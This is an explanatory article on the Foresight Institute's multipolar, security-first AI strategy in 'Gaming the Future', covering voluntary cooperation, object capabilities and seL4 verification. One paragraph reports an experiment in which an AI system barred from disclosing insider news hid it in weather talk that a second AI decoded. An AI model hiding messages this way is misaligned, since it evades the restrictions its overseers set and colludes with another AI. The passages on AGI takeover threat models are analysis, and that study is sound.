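# The Foresight Institute's security-first, multipolar strategy for AI: the Intelligent Cooperation program and "Gaming the Future"

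## What are Foresight's Intelligent Cooperation program and its 2022 book?

The Foresight Institute is an American research nonprofit that has promoted nanotechnology and other emerging technologies since the 1980s. Intelligent Cooperation is its program on computing. *Gaming the Future: Technologies for Intelligent Voluntary Cooperation* (2022), by Allison Duettmann, Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson, gives the fullest account of the ideas behind the program. The authors think people can live safely alongside advanced AI if many AI systems deal with people, and with one another, on terms that each party is free to refuse. This requires computer security good enough that nobody can get around those terms by breaking in. Much other writing on AI safety starts instead with how to give one very capable system the right goals.

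### The strategy and its basic terms

*Gaming the Future* starts from institutions that already work tolerably well. Property, prices and contracts let billions of people with conflicting aims leave each other alone or trade for mutual benefit, without first settling whose aims are right. The book proposes bringing AI systems into this arrangement as new participants, deployed by many parties for many purposes, and keeping any one of them from growing strong enough to take over. Because more and more dealings pass through computers, this requires software that intruders cannot break into. It also requires physical defenses run by many parties who watch one another. The book also aims to improve the arrangement with cryptography that lets strangers make and keep bargains that are too risky or costly today.

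*Alignment* means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its developers, or people in general, intend. A system is misaligned if it satisfies a request but misses the point, like a child who is asked to tidy a bedroom and pushes everything under the bed.

A *multipolar* world has many actors of comparable power, none of them able to dominate the rest. A *singleton* is one actor, human or AI, that controls the world at the highest level. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, the online version of the book's AI chapter, applies the term "singleton" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across intellectual tasks and that many expect to surpass them soon afterwards. It argues for a multipolar world largely by arguing against letting such a system, or its owner, become a singleton.

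The *offense-defense balance* compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent or survive the attack. For example, a cheap bicycle lock that holds off a thief with power tools for ten minutes shifts the balance in the owner's favor. Much of Foresight's strategy depends on this balance. If AI lets attackers succeed with far fewer resources than defenders need, being free to refuse a deal will not protect a party.

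### From nanotechnology to AI

Peterson and the engineer Eric Drexler founded the institute in 1986, according to its current description of itself. Foresight's longer history, *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, links the founding to the publication that spring of Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, a popular book about machines that could build things atom by atom. The blurb for Foresight's podcast gives 1987, but 1986 is better supported.

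AI was part of the subject from the start, because Drexler expected automated engineering design to multiply what atom-by-atom manufacturing could do. Computer security became part of it because of worry about misuse, and the agenda of a 1995 members' meeting listed it as important for the safe development of nanotechnology. Foresight held a conference on molecular manufacturing and AGI in 2010, and in 2016 and 2017 it ran workshops on AI and on blockchains, the ledgers shared by many computers that underlie cryptocurrencies.

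Miller supplies most of the engineering. Foresight Institute's author biographies describe Miller as a former Google research scientist who is now chief scientist at Agoric, which builds tools for smart contracts (agreements written as programs that execute automatically). Miller was also the main designer of E, a programming language that relies on object capabilities. An object capability is an unforgeable reference to a resource, such as a file, that also grants permission to use it. A program without the reference cannot access the file.

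Peterson, a past president of the institute, has written and lectured on nanotechnology and computer security for general audiences. She connects the book to Drexler's original concern about careless or hostile people having powerful technologies. Duettmann is the institute's chief executive and directs the Intelligent Cooperation program. She has a master's degree in philosophy and public policy with a focus on AI safety, and she later revised the book for new readers.

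### The 2017 paper

The same three people published a first sketch of the strategy five years before the book. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017) wrote *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* for a colloquium on catastrophic and existential risk at the University of California, Los Angeles. They offered a range of options to broaden the discussion and said they were not proposing a single coherent strategy. But throughout the paper they distrust centralized "solutions" and treat cybersecurity as the precondition for every other proposal, whereas most lists of catastrophic risks would include it as just another item.

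Peterson and colleagues argue that security against distant dangers would also protect against nearer ones. Advanced nanotechnology could do everything a biological weapon does and more, so a world safe against it would already be safe against biological attack. An AGI loose on the internet would find and exploit weaknesses in software, so a world safe against AGI would already be safe against ordinary hackers. Their most urgent recommendation was therefore a mundane one, to rework the US electric grid's software using capabilities.

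But a system that defeats today's hackers may still fall to AGI. The authors meant to close that gap with mathematical proof, because a correct proof about a program holds however clever the attacker is. Most of the techniques dated from the 1960s and 1970s, and a software industry worth trillions of dollars had grown up without them, so the authors did not expect them to spread unaided. They predicted that after a major breach, organizations would probably spend even more on the methods that had just failed, because those were the recognized best practices.

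On AI, the paper is a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) centers on a single AGI that suddenly outgrows every rival. Peterson and colleagues agreed with Bostrom that a sudden takeoff was likelier and more dangerous than a gradual one, but disagreed about the remedy. They reasoned that if people have enough control over the first AGI to choose its ultimate goal, they can also stop it from taking over alone, and can release the technology to many parties at once as systems that check one another. In their account, civilization is already a superintelligence of this sort, composed of people, firms, states and machines with no common goal. They took the US Constitution as a precedent because its drafters tried to avoid tyranny and did not expect to produce an ideal government.

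Peterson and colleagues acknowledged a problem with the sketch. Engineers could design a shared defense system long before anyone could build it. The first side able to build it might then use its lead to attack, or its rivals might attack earlier for fear of that. Peterson and colleagues hoped that all sides would deploy such a system simultaneously, but admitted that they saw no simple answer if that did not happen.

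Much of this material went into the book, including the comparison with the Constitution and a table of six techniques for keeping an agent faithful to whoever gives it a task, such as restricting what it may do and rewarding cooperation. But the authors' view of people's economic prospects changed. In 2017 they thought AGI would probably leave human skills with little or no economic value, and they suggested an "Inheritance Day", Drexler's scheme for giving every living person an equal, tradable share of the unclaimed resources of space. In the online AI chapter they rely instead on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything.

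### From seminar to book

Duettmann, Miller and Peterson held talks on the book's themes while they were drafting it, under the working title *Voluntary Intelligent Cooperation*. They announced these monthly meetings at the program's first seminar, which is summarized in Foresight Institute's *Intelligent Cooperation Intro*. Peterson warned that monitoring whole populations was becoming cheap enough for governments to stop freedom movements before they grew. Miller called the world's software "insecurable", which is worse than insecure. He said engineers had known for decades how to build secure systems, but markets rewarded only functionality. He expected automated AI hacking tools to be testing every system before long, and put some hope in cryptocurrency software, where theft quickly eliminates weak programs and those that remain are likely to be secure.

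The speakers who followed came from well outside AI research. Duettmann's acknowledgments list the economists Vernon Smith and Robin Hanson, Taiwan's digital minister Audrey Tang, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, several founders of cryptocurrency projects, and Gernot Heiser, who helped lead the work on seL4. seL4, which also appears in the book, is a small operating-system kernel, the innermost layer of a computer's software. Researchers have formally proved that its code meets its specification under stated assumptions.

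Foresight then published the chapters on Substack, a newsletter platform, as what Duettmann, Peterson and Miller called a "living book". They invited comments, ran a weekly book club through May and June, offered prizes for answers to questions in the chapters, and planned to add the winning ideas to the text. The institute's own press published the 182-page printed edition. The web page for that edition, *Gaming the Future*, carries five endorsements. Three of the endorsers (the AI researcher Peter Norvig, the novelist David Brin and the software engineer Kate Sills) had given seminars in the program, so their praise is hardly independent.

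*Gaming the Future* addresses three questions in order: how to help civilization cooperate better, how to help it defend itself better, and how to do both in light of AI. The LessWrong edition, which is the shortest, opens with Duettmann's *Meet the Players*, a chapter on differences in values. The second chapter presents voluntary cooperation as the way to live with those differences. The third covers technologies for cooperating, the fourth and fifth cover physical and digital defense, the sixth covers AI, and a closing chapter covers the far future.

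"Gaming the Future" introduces AI late, and the Substack version opens the AI chapter by asking the reader to pretend that computer security is a solved problem. Its argument about AI systems restraining one another therefore depends on the success of the preceding chapters.

### Print, Substack and LessWrong

Three versions are in circulation, and they differ in both substance and length. The third, dated 25 October 2024, is a series of posts on LessWrong, an online forum where people concerned with AI risk have long debated. In *Gaming the Future*, Duettmann (2024) described this version as updated, "much simplified", and useful as background to defensive accelerationism (a proposal to speed up protective technologies) and to the institute's AI grants.

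Chapter titles are a safer guide than chapter numbers, which differ between versions. On Substack, a foreword and an overview take up the first two places, so AI is the ninth chapter and Foresight Institute's *Iterate The Game* is the tenth. The Substack numbering is also inconsistent, since the AI chapter refers readers to "Chapter 2" for disagreements about values, but the chapter on that subject is third.

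The changes in wording are more informative, and they are easy to see because Foresight Institute's *Overview*, the second Substack chapter, and the summary Duettmann posted on LessWrong share most of their sentences.

| Subject | Substack overview | LessWrong summary |
|---|---|---|
| Blockchain | "makes institutions incorruptible" | claim removed |
| Smart contracts | "democratize the right of contract" | "might democratize" it |
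| Biotechnology | "will deliver healthier lives" | "might give us healthier lives" |
| seL4 | "an excellent example of a provably secure system" | sentence removed |
| Cryptocurrency as a testing ground | gives "a better chance" of building fully secure software | "provides inspiration" for building it |

Duettmann did not soften everything. The LessWrong summary still has cryptocurrency granting "monetary sovereignty", with no "might" attached.

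On the two sentences that she removed, the Substack overview is also bolder than the 2017 paper. It is the least guarded statement of the strategy, so reading it alone would give an incomplete picture. The 2017 paper describes what happened to The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. Hackers exploited a bug and took about $60 million, and the Ethereum community changed its software to undo the theft. Peterson and colleagues called this a terrible precedent because it meant that later decisions could override what the system had recorded. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that blockchain makes institutions incorruptible. They were also more cautious about seL4, which they described as a kernel that "seems to be secure" and whose proof depends on assumptions about the hardware beneath it.

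The online AI chapter is also hard to date. It describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues on steganography, the hiding of messages inside innocent-looking text. The researchers gave an AI system bad inside news about Microsoft and forbade it to disclose the news, but allowed it to talk about the weather. When asked about investing in the company, the system mentioned clouds on the horizon, and a second AI system correctly interpreted the warning. This work appears to postdate the 2022 printing, which suggests that someone revised the chapter after the book came out. A passage on research by Andrew Critch and colleagues, about AI agents that cooperate after inspecting each other's source code, may also have been added later, though its timing is less clear. The online chapter is therefore good evidence of the authors' later thinking about AI, but less reliable for their views in 2022.

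## Why does the book build on voluntary cooperation instead of shared values?

Both online editions of *Gaming the Future* start from disagreement about values, which the authors expect to grow. *Meet the Players* draws on the social intuitionist model, a psychological theory that people judge right and wrong by intuition and find their reasons afterwards. Evolution and culture shape those intuitions, so the authors do not expect philosophical argument to reconcile them. People are still similar enough to guess each other's reactions. But Robin Hanson, an economist the authors often cite, expects values to drift faster as technology changes faster, and artificial minds may have little in common with human ones.

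This psychology explains why people disagree today, but it does not show that they always will. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the long-run effects of AI, compares the search for good values to building aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight. People might likewise converge on good values if they tried. Forethought still expects only limited convergence. People may agree about health and wealth partly because both are useful for almost any goal. It is therefore reasonable to look for rules that work without deeper agreement.

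### From disagreement to bargaining

*Gaming the Future* builds on *voluntarism*, the rule that every party is free to refuse an interaction. Its case for this rule depends on *Pareto-preferred* changes. A change is Pareto-preferred if at least one party prefers the new situation and nobody prefers the old one. Each party judges by its own standards, so nobody has to weigh one party's gain against another's loss. The book argues that such comparisons may become meaningless between very different kinds of mind.

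A more ambitious rule would favor any change whose total gains exceed its total losses, but the losers will resist. Suppose Alice plans to make a change without Bob's consent, on the grounds that she will gain more than he loses. Bob can see this coming and may attack first, which gives Alice a reason to weaken him before he does. *Gaming the Future* calls this a Hobbesian trap, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, and it can start a war that neither side wanted.

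When people can refuse an interaction, they normally accept only if they expect to gain from it. Voluntary interactions should therefore tend to be Pareto-preferred, meaning that they make someone better off and no one worse off, though Foresight Institute's *Overview* calls this only a "rule of thumb". It calls a civilization that keeps moving in such directions *Paretotropian*, by analogy with plants that grow toward light. Differences in values can even help. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* lists moral trade as one of their benefits, since each side can give way on what matters less to it.

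Miller had applied the idea to software decades earlier, in *Markets and Computation* (1988), written with Drexler. The paper describes programs whose components charge one another for services. A compiler, which translates code into a form a machine can run, could speed up such a program by merging components that belong to different investors. Miller and Drexler proposed a compiler that would use the savings to guarantee that at least one component gained and none lost. The components would then have a reason to agree to the merger, and could still bargain over how to share the savings.

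### A worked example

Suppose a change is worth 10 dollars to Ana and 10 to Ben, and costs Chloe 1. The total gain is 19 dollars, but the change is not Pareto-preferred because Chloe prefers things as they are. A payment of 1 dollar would leave her no worse off, which meets the definition but gives her no reason to agree. Any larger payment would leave her better off. If Ana and Ben each pay her 2 dollars, they gain 8 each and she gains 3.

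All three would also gain if Chloe received 2 dollars or 17, so the rule does not determine how they divide the money. Chloe can hold out for most of it, and if Ana and Ben refuse, all three lose a deal that would have benefited them. A reader of *Meet the Players* raised a similar problem in a comment, using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split ten tokens, and the other either accepts the split or destroys all the tokens. One token is better than none, but a player who always accepts one token will keep getting such offers. Someone agreed in a reply and recommended voluntary cooperation "whether or not it leads to pareto-preferred outcomes". On that view, the basic rule is that anyone is free to refuse, and following it often leads to Pareto-preferred results.

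Now add Dev, who lives next door and would lose 5 dollars from the noise. Nobody has asked him.

| Person | Change alone | Chloe receives 4 | Dev also receives 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +10 | +8 | +5 |
| Ben | +10 | +8 | +5 |
| Chloe | −1 | +3 | +3 |
| Dev | −5 | −5 | +1 |

Ana, Ben and Chloe would sign the deal without Dev whether he loses 5 dollars or 25. If he loses 25, the deal does more harm than good, even though all three signers consented. Economists call a cost like Dev's an *externality*. To protect him, someone has to notice that the deal affects him, and the rules have to give him a right to refuse it or be compensated.

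The authors reply that most people's activities hardly affect one another. Carol and Dave can trade in another part of the world without affecting Alice and Bob, so millions of separate deals can add up to a gain for all. This argument works poorly for something like air pollution. Duettmann (2025), in *Skim the Manual*, credits the fall in sulfur dioxide to "a mix of competition and digitalization". But in the United States, a 1990 law set a mandatory cap on sulfur dioxide from power plants and let their owners trade permits voluntarily under it.

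### Why cheats may want to keep the rule

A *Schelling point* is a solution that people converge on without agreeing to it beforehand, because each expects the others to choose it. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea, and Duettmann illustrates it with a game. Two players who cannot communicate each write down how much of 100 dollars they want. If the claims total 100 or less, both get what they claimed. Otherwise, they get nothing. Most people would claim 50. Rivers and mountain ranges often become borders for a similar reason.

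Duettmann thinks voluntarism is becoming a Schelling point for civilization. Even someone who profits from occasional cheating has reason to support the norm of voluntarism, because weakening it would let everyone else cheat too. She compares voluntarism to the US Constitution, which neither political side considers ideal but both prefer to the risks of a convention to rewrite it. She is wary of exceptions because they set precedents. For example, under a 1976 provision for emergency powers, the United States had 35 active emergencies in 2020, each of which the president renewed every year.

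Miller and Drexler's *Comparative Ecology* (1988) gives a more exact version of the argument. It draws on two tournaments in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod had computer programs play the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always scores higher in a single round, but Axelrod's matches averaged 200 rounds. The winner of both tournaments, Tit for Tat, cooperated first and then copied its opponent's previous move. Over 200 rounds, two Tit for Tat programs score 600 points each, while a program that always defects against Tit for Tat scores 204, with 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other 199.

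Miller and Drexler acknowledge, however, that a cheating program could have won if enough of the other programs had never retaliated. The result also depends on players meeting again and being able to punish one another. A party too strong to punish lacks this reason to cooperate, which is why the book argues for a multipolar world as well as a norm of voluntary cooperation.

### Dividing power

Natural language is Duettmann's ideal of decentralization, since no authority decides what words mean. She places markets in the middle, because managers give orders within firms but nobody runs the whole market. Governments are more centralized, but the US Constitution left many powers to individuals and the states and divided the rest among three branches. Duettmann wants to decentralize further through *subsidiarity*, the principle of making each joint decision at the smallest scale that can handle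 it. In one of her examples, villagers in the Swiss Valais may draw on common streams in return for a few days of maintenance a year. She points out that these communities are small and that mountains help them control access.

The Constitution is a more troubling example than she suggests. The delegates of 1787 struck a bargain that protected slavery, and the enslaved people who suffered under it had no say. Like Dev, they were outsiders to the deal, but they had far more to lose. Abolition took a civil war and an amendment that the defeated states had little choice but to accept.

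Duettmann also cites the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648 and let each state settle its religious practices with little interference. She is most interested in its guarantors, outside powers that the treaty obliged to defend the constitution of the Holy Roman Empire if an injured party called on them. She sees this as an early form of collective security, in which other states combine against any member that threatens the peace. She calls a system that grows stronger by correcting such threats "antifragile multipolarity".

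She gives the guarantors as Spain and France, but historians usually name France and Sweden. France was also a poor guarantor, since it seized the imperial city of Strasbourg in 1681. States can evidently design a mechanism to correct imbalances of power, but this example gives little reason to trust the strongest states to run it.

### Civilization as a superintelligence

The authors kept their 2017 view of civilization as a superintelligence, and Duettmann supports it with a thought experiment from *Comparative Ecology*, in which someone puts something in a box and passes it problems and rewards through a window. A box of algae and fish can turn light into chemical energy, but will mostly ignore the reward. A person can solve many more problems, and an industrial civilization, with access to algae, fish and the researchers of Bell Labs, can solve vastly more than a person. If intelligence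 is the ability to solve problems that come from outside, civilization has far more of it than any individual.

This ability comes from combining what different people know. Nobody knows how to make a pencil from scratch, yet thousands of strangers cooperate to produce one. A postal clerk does not need to know that a parcel is a birthday present, and the sender does not need to know the airline schedule. Duettmann compares this to object-oriented programming, in which programmers build large systems from small units that hide their inner workings and respond to requests.

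Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* adds that this superintelligence is aligned with human interests because it increasingly favors voluntary cooperation. There is strong evidence that living standards have risen. The share of people living on less than $1.90 a day fell from about nine in ten around 1820 to about one in ten in 2015. Literacy and health have also improved greatly, and people with almost any set of values would welcome these gains.

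But the box test measures only how many problems a civilization can solve, not whose problems they are. People in a market work for rewards, so they may put more effort into a rich customer's whim than a poor person's illness. Miller and Drexler were also describing "idealized" markets, in which software makes theft impossible, and they noted that human markets exist alongside government and crime. Whether real markets serve people as well as idealized ones depends on how free people are to refuse a bad deal.

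### Has violence declined?

The book's history begins with the claim that life has become less violent, and therefore more voluntary. The earlier Substack version of the chapter, Foresight Institute's *Skim the Manual*, gives figures in a note. Violence killed from under 5% to about 60% of people in the prehistoric and non-state societies covered, while international violence caused 0.04% of deaths worldwide in 2007. This comparison exaggerates the change because the 2007 figure leaves out murder and civil war. Another note cites the researchers Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, who suggest that the "Long Peace" since the Second World War may be only a gap between major wars, which seem to occur about once a century. The LessWrong version omits both notes, though Duettmann now says the decline has been imperfect, "especially more recently".

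Even if violence has fallen, voluntary cooperation may not be the main cause. Steven Pinker, whose history of violence the authors cite, credits both commerce and states that claimed a monopoly on force. If he is right, compulsion helped create the conditions in which people can refuse to cooperate. The authors also accept some compulsion, since their plan includes forced defense against mass attack.

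### Who is free to refuse?

Pareto-preferred changes start from the existing distribution of property. If one person owns the only well in a desert, the neighbors may trade their land for water, and each sale leaves both sides better off than no sale. These sales count as Pareto-preferred regardless of how the owner got the well. The authors hope that growth will make such disputes less important. *Meet the Players* cites Drexler's argument that if technology greatly expands the available resources, fighting over them becomes less attractive than cooperating. Growth may help people who can take part in it, but it does little for those with nothing to trade, and people may find it hard to trade with far abler AIs.

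Critics of libertarianism have long made this objection, and the chapter draws heavily on libertarian ideas. Its Substack notes cite Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. In the podcast episode *David Friedman*, the book club discusses the chapter with Friedman, an economist who has argued that private firms could provide even law and policing.

The neighbors in the desert can refuse to buy the water only by going thirsty. *Gaming the Future* calls an action voluntary if it depends on the party's "internal logic", but that definition is too broad. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint also follows an internal logic, because they prefer life to money. Calling this robbery but the water sale a trade requires a prior view of what each party is entitled to.

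Duettmann's main remedy for lopsided power is to give people alternatives. They would belong to many overlapping communities, so that none has much hold over them, and would build new institutions that can outcompete bad ones. This helps people who have somewhere else to go, such as engineers on an open-source project, who can leave a company that loses interest and continue the work elsewhere.

Some parties cannot consent. On children, the Substack version cites Taking Children Seriously, a philosophy of education in which parents and children look for solutions they all prefer. That may be possible with a ten-year-old, but nobody can negotiate with a baby about a vaccination. Animals show their preferences by what they seek and avoid, but they cannot propose terms or enforce a contract.

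Foresight Institute's *Iterate the Game* acknowledges that future generations have no say in today's decisions. It offers two substitutes, which are that people alive today care about their descendants and that they want to leave arrangements good enough that their descendants won't overthrow them. But care leaves future people dependent on the goodwill of the living, and fear of revolt protects only those who will be strong enough to rebel.

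In the same closing chapter, the authors make their most important concession, that the meaning of "voluntarism" is not fixed and "emerges from negotiation". The system of rights people develop to coordinate determines which acts count as voluntary. The authors treat control over one's own body as settled but expect new disputes over matters such as resources in space. In the revised LessWrong text, they go further and reject the hope that philosophy could supply the definition. They compare the boundary of what counts as voluntary to the rule that people become consenting adults at 18, which is wrong in some cases but simple enough to be stable.

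This makes voluntarism less neutral than it appears. People with different values will disagree about whether a polluter or a well owner is using force, and powerful parties will have more influence over the convention that settles the matter. There is still a practical case for the rule, because a crude line that everyone recognizes may prevent more conflict than a fairer one that they dispute. That case is more convincing for parties that can seriously hurt one another than for those whom nobody has reason to fear.

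### Cooperation at subsistence

Voluntary choices could also lead to a world that few people today would choose. The last chapter quotes Hanson's calculation that if income doubled just once a century, it would grow by a factor of 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, which seems impossible with the 10⁷⁰ atoms available in our galaxy. Economic growth would have to slow, while groups that choose to have many descendants would keep multiplying. Income per person would eventually fall to near the minimum needed to survive.

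*Gaming the Future* accepts this prospect but denies that subsistence must involve suffering. If the most efficient work requires no thinking, there will be nobody to suffer. If it requires thinking, the book sees no reason why unhappy workers would outcompete happy ones. It also expects some people to stay in pockets of surplus that could be far larger than today's world.

But if suffering makes no difference to efficiency, competition will not eliminate it either. In a talk about the world after advanced AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries more broadly that even if developers solve the technical problem of alignment, good values may lose out to "locust-like" ones that pursue growth and power for their own sake. In Hanson's scenario, no one has to use force. Each group freely decides how many descendants to have, and having more leaves less for everyone who later shares the same resources.

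## How could software resist an attacker of any intelligence?

Foresight's strategy depends on software that keeps out even a very capable intruder. The LessWrong edition of *Gaming the Future* argues that such software is possible because digital boundaries, unlike walls, need not give way to a strong enough force. A program with no route to a file does not gain one by being more intelligent. Ordinary processors already keep each program's memory separate, and many programming languages stop one part of a program from interfering with another.

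The authors also think digital defenses must be nearly perfect. A burglar has to spend time on every house, so better locks slow down each burglary. Malware, however, takes almost no effort to copy and spreads using its victims' own machines, so the authors expect someone to attack every vulnerable system that outsiders can reach.

Today's software has good boundaries but is still insecure. A sealed program would be useless because programs have to share files and call on one another, so programmers open holes in the boundaries. "Gaming the Future" attributes most insecurity to holes that are too wide. It compares this to giving a delivery company the keys to your house so that it can collect one package, when handing over the package would be safer.

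### Sorting a file

Mainstream systems use *access control lists*. Each file has a list of the accounts that may use it, and a program normally runs with all the permissions of the person who started it. Suppose Maya has 5,000 files and wants to sort a guest list.

1. Maya starts a sorting program and types the name of the guest list.
2. The operating system runs the program under Maya's account.
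3. The program asks to open the guest list. The system finds Maya on that file's access list and agrees.
4. The program writes out the sorted names.

If an attacker has corrupted the sorting program, the program can request Maya's tax records in step 3, and the system will find Maya on that list too. The program can delete all 5,000 files, and can usually send copies over the internet first, without breaking any rule.

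With object capabilities, the unforgeable references that Miller built into the language E, the request goes differently.

1. Maya selects the guest list in a file window. The window is trusted software that holds capabilities for all her files.
2. The window gives the sorting program a capability to read the guest list and another to write one new file.
3. The program reads the names and writes them out in order.

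A corrupted program can still scramble the names or write nothing. But it can't open the tax records, because it has no reference to them, and it has no internet connection to leak the guest list. Maya loses one sorted copy and keeps the original. The same limits apply if the program is merely faulty, which is why "Gaming the Future" treats bugs and attacks as one problem.

This is the *principle of least authority*, under which a program gets only the access it needs for its current task. Maya does not have to answer extra security questions, because choosing the file also gives the program permission to use it.

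Capabilities are less useful for assigning blame. Like a concert ticket, a capability works for whoever holds it, and the holder can pass it on. If Maya lets a colleague post to a shared calendar and somebody fills it with junk, nobody can tell from the capability alone who did it. *Gaming the Future* uses identities to respond to such damage. A technique called Horton attaches a responsible party to each request, so that others can stop dealing with anyone who misbehaves. This deters parties who need future cooperation, but not an intruder who needs to succeed only once, so the book relies on capabilities to prevent damage.

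### What did the seL4 team prove?

Capabilities protect Maya only if the software that enforces them is correct. The lowest layer of that software is the kernel, which has unlimited access to the hardware. The main evidence in *Gaming the Future* that a kernel can be correct is seL4, a kernel that uses object capabilities. Gernot Heiser, who co-wrote the main seL4 papers, was the guest for the book club's session on this material, Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Cyber Threats*. The claims in those papers are more careful than the book's.

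In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues described a kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, the language closest to what the processor runs. They wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do and derived a more detailed one from a working prototype. They proved that the C code does only what the detailed specification allows, and that the detailed specification does only what the abstract one allows.

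Klein and colleagues' treatment of attackers matters most for the book's claim. They assumed that a program running on the kernel might do anything with the memory it can reach and might send the kernel any request. The proof therefore covers malicious programs however ingenious they are, not only known attacks, as long as its other assumptions hold. It shows, for example, that no such program can crash the kernel or trap it in an endless loop.

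People devised and guided this proof and a computer checked the steps, although *Gaming the Future* calls it automated. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on tools, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. Verification exposed 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 already found through student projects and work on a second type of processor.

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) brought together later proofs that dealt more directly with security. If engineers configure the kernel suitably, a program can never gain more access than the system's policy allows, change data without permission, or learn another program's secrets through the channels that the proof covers. Another proof showed that the compiled kernel matches the C code, so users do not have to trust the compiler. By then, there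 were 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications for about 10,000 lines of code.

### What did the red team try?

As a practical test, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) hired a "red team" of professional hackers to attack several vehicles before and after researchers rebuilt their software. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, report that the hackers first had six weeks with the original vehicles, their documentation and their source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They took over a hobby quadcopter in flight by telling it to ignore its operator and then crashing the operator's computer. According to Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, the hackers broke into Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself, within an hour.

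The researchers rebuilt the quadcopter first, and the red team could not break into it in another six weeks. The new software included about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, much of it in a language that rules out common memory errors. seL4 played no part in this result because it was not yet installed.

The next phase tested seL4, which now ran on the mission computers of both aircraft, with critical software in one compartment and ordinary Linux with camera software in another. The red team received full administrator control of the Linux compartment, as if it had already broken in. In six weeks, it could not break out of that compartment. During one quadcopter flight, it destroyed the camera application, but this did not affect the flight controls.

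In February 2017, Little Bird flew over Arizona with a safety pilot aboard while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by members of the seL4 team, reports that the attack compromised some subsystems but that the pilot never had to touch the controls.

*Gaming the Future* claims that no other software has withstood such an attack, and that the red team made no progress toward an exploitable flaw. The red team was more cautious in its final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote. It called the vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack" and identified no failures of isolation in the verified components it assessed. Hackers at the 2021 DEF CON convention also failed to take over the quadcopter, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors*. DARPA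 (2025) still knew of no successful attack on the rebuilt helicopter.

Six weeks of work by human experts cannot show what a superintelligent attacker would find, so only the proof supports the part of the book's claim that covers such attackers. The red team's work is mainly useful for checking the proof's assumptions, for example that the engineers divided the system sensibly.

### What does the proof leave out?

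The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the parts that users have to trust, including about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, about 1,200 lines of startup code, and the management of the processor's caches (small, fast stores of recently used data). Users also have to trust any device that can write directly to memory, or verify the software that controls it.

Developers continue to find defects outside the proofs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) fixed a flaw, present in every version since 4.0.0, that let some programs crash the kernel in an unverified configuration for x86 processors. *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a possible crash in cache maintenance on older Arm processors. Later in 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported more problems. According to *seL4 News*, the resulting fixes and audit involved code that the proofs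 do not cover.

This record supports the value of proof, but buyers of seL4 still have to check which processor and settings the proofs cover. Fisher and colleagues describe a similar pattern in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. Random testing exposed bugs in its unverified front end and in its model of the hardware. But in its verified middle stages, the testers used about six years of processor time without finding the kind of errors they had found in every other compiler.

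#### Hardware and timing

*Gaming the Future* warns that manufacturers could build secret trapdoors into their chips. It says the US National Security Agency has probably used national security letters to make companies such as Intel and AMD do this. The book offers no evidence of such an order, and these letters are normally FBI demands for records. But researchers have built trapdoors into analog circuitry that are extremely hard to detect, so the technical danger is real.

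One defense is to arrange circuits at random on a reprogrammable chip, so that its manufacturer cannot know where to put a trapdoor. Another is to have many independent computers repeat a calculation and compare the results, as public blockchains do. Both cost far more than ordinary computing, and the authors expect them to be worthwhile only for some activities, such as trade in cryptocurrency. Most other software would still run on hardware that its users have to trust.

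A program may also be able to work out a secret from how long another program takes to finish a task, and two programs can signal to each other by speeding up or slowing down a shared processor. The verification company Proofcraft completed the proof of confidentiality for seL4 on 64-bit Arm processors in 2026, but the seL4 proofs still do not cover timing. They therefore protect better against a program that tries to alter data than against one that tries to leak it.

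#### Wrong specifications and deceived people

A program can match its specification and still do the wrong thing. In their 2009 paper, Klein and colleagues acknowledged the cynic's objection that a verified program has "precisely the same bugs that the specification contains". They replied that the specification is a third as long as the C code and easier to understand, and that a proof eliminates whole classes of bugs.

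Specifying a whole system is harder. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the final step, from theorems about the kernel to the security of the aircraft, was an informal argument. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorized operator may give any command, including one that crashes the aircraft, so a thief with the operator's credentials could do the same. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) similarly criticizes the program's guarantee about messages for protecting only against malformed ones.

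People can also give their access away. *Gaming the Future* concedes that a fraudulent email can trick Maya out of a capability just as it can trick her out of a password. Least authority limits how much she loses from one mistake, but it does not prevent the mistake. This weakness may be the largest gap in a defense against an attacker of any intelligence, since a more intelligent attacker would probably be better at deceiving people.

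### The attack surface

Since large systems will always contain flaws, *Gaming the Future* also proposes ways to limit the damage. It represents risk as a grid with a row for every program or person that might fail and a column for every valuable resource. A square is red if that program or person could damage that resource. The red squares make up the system's *attack surface*.

For example, if ten programs can each damage 100 files, there are 1,000 red squares, one for each pairing of a program with a file it can damage. If each program needs only two files, the principle of least authority limits it to those two, which leaves 20 red squares. Testing and proof can reduce the risk further by leaving fewer programs that are likely to fail.

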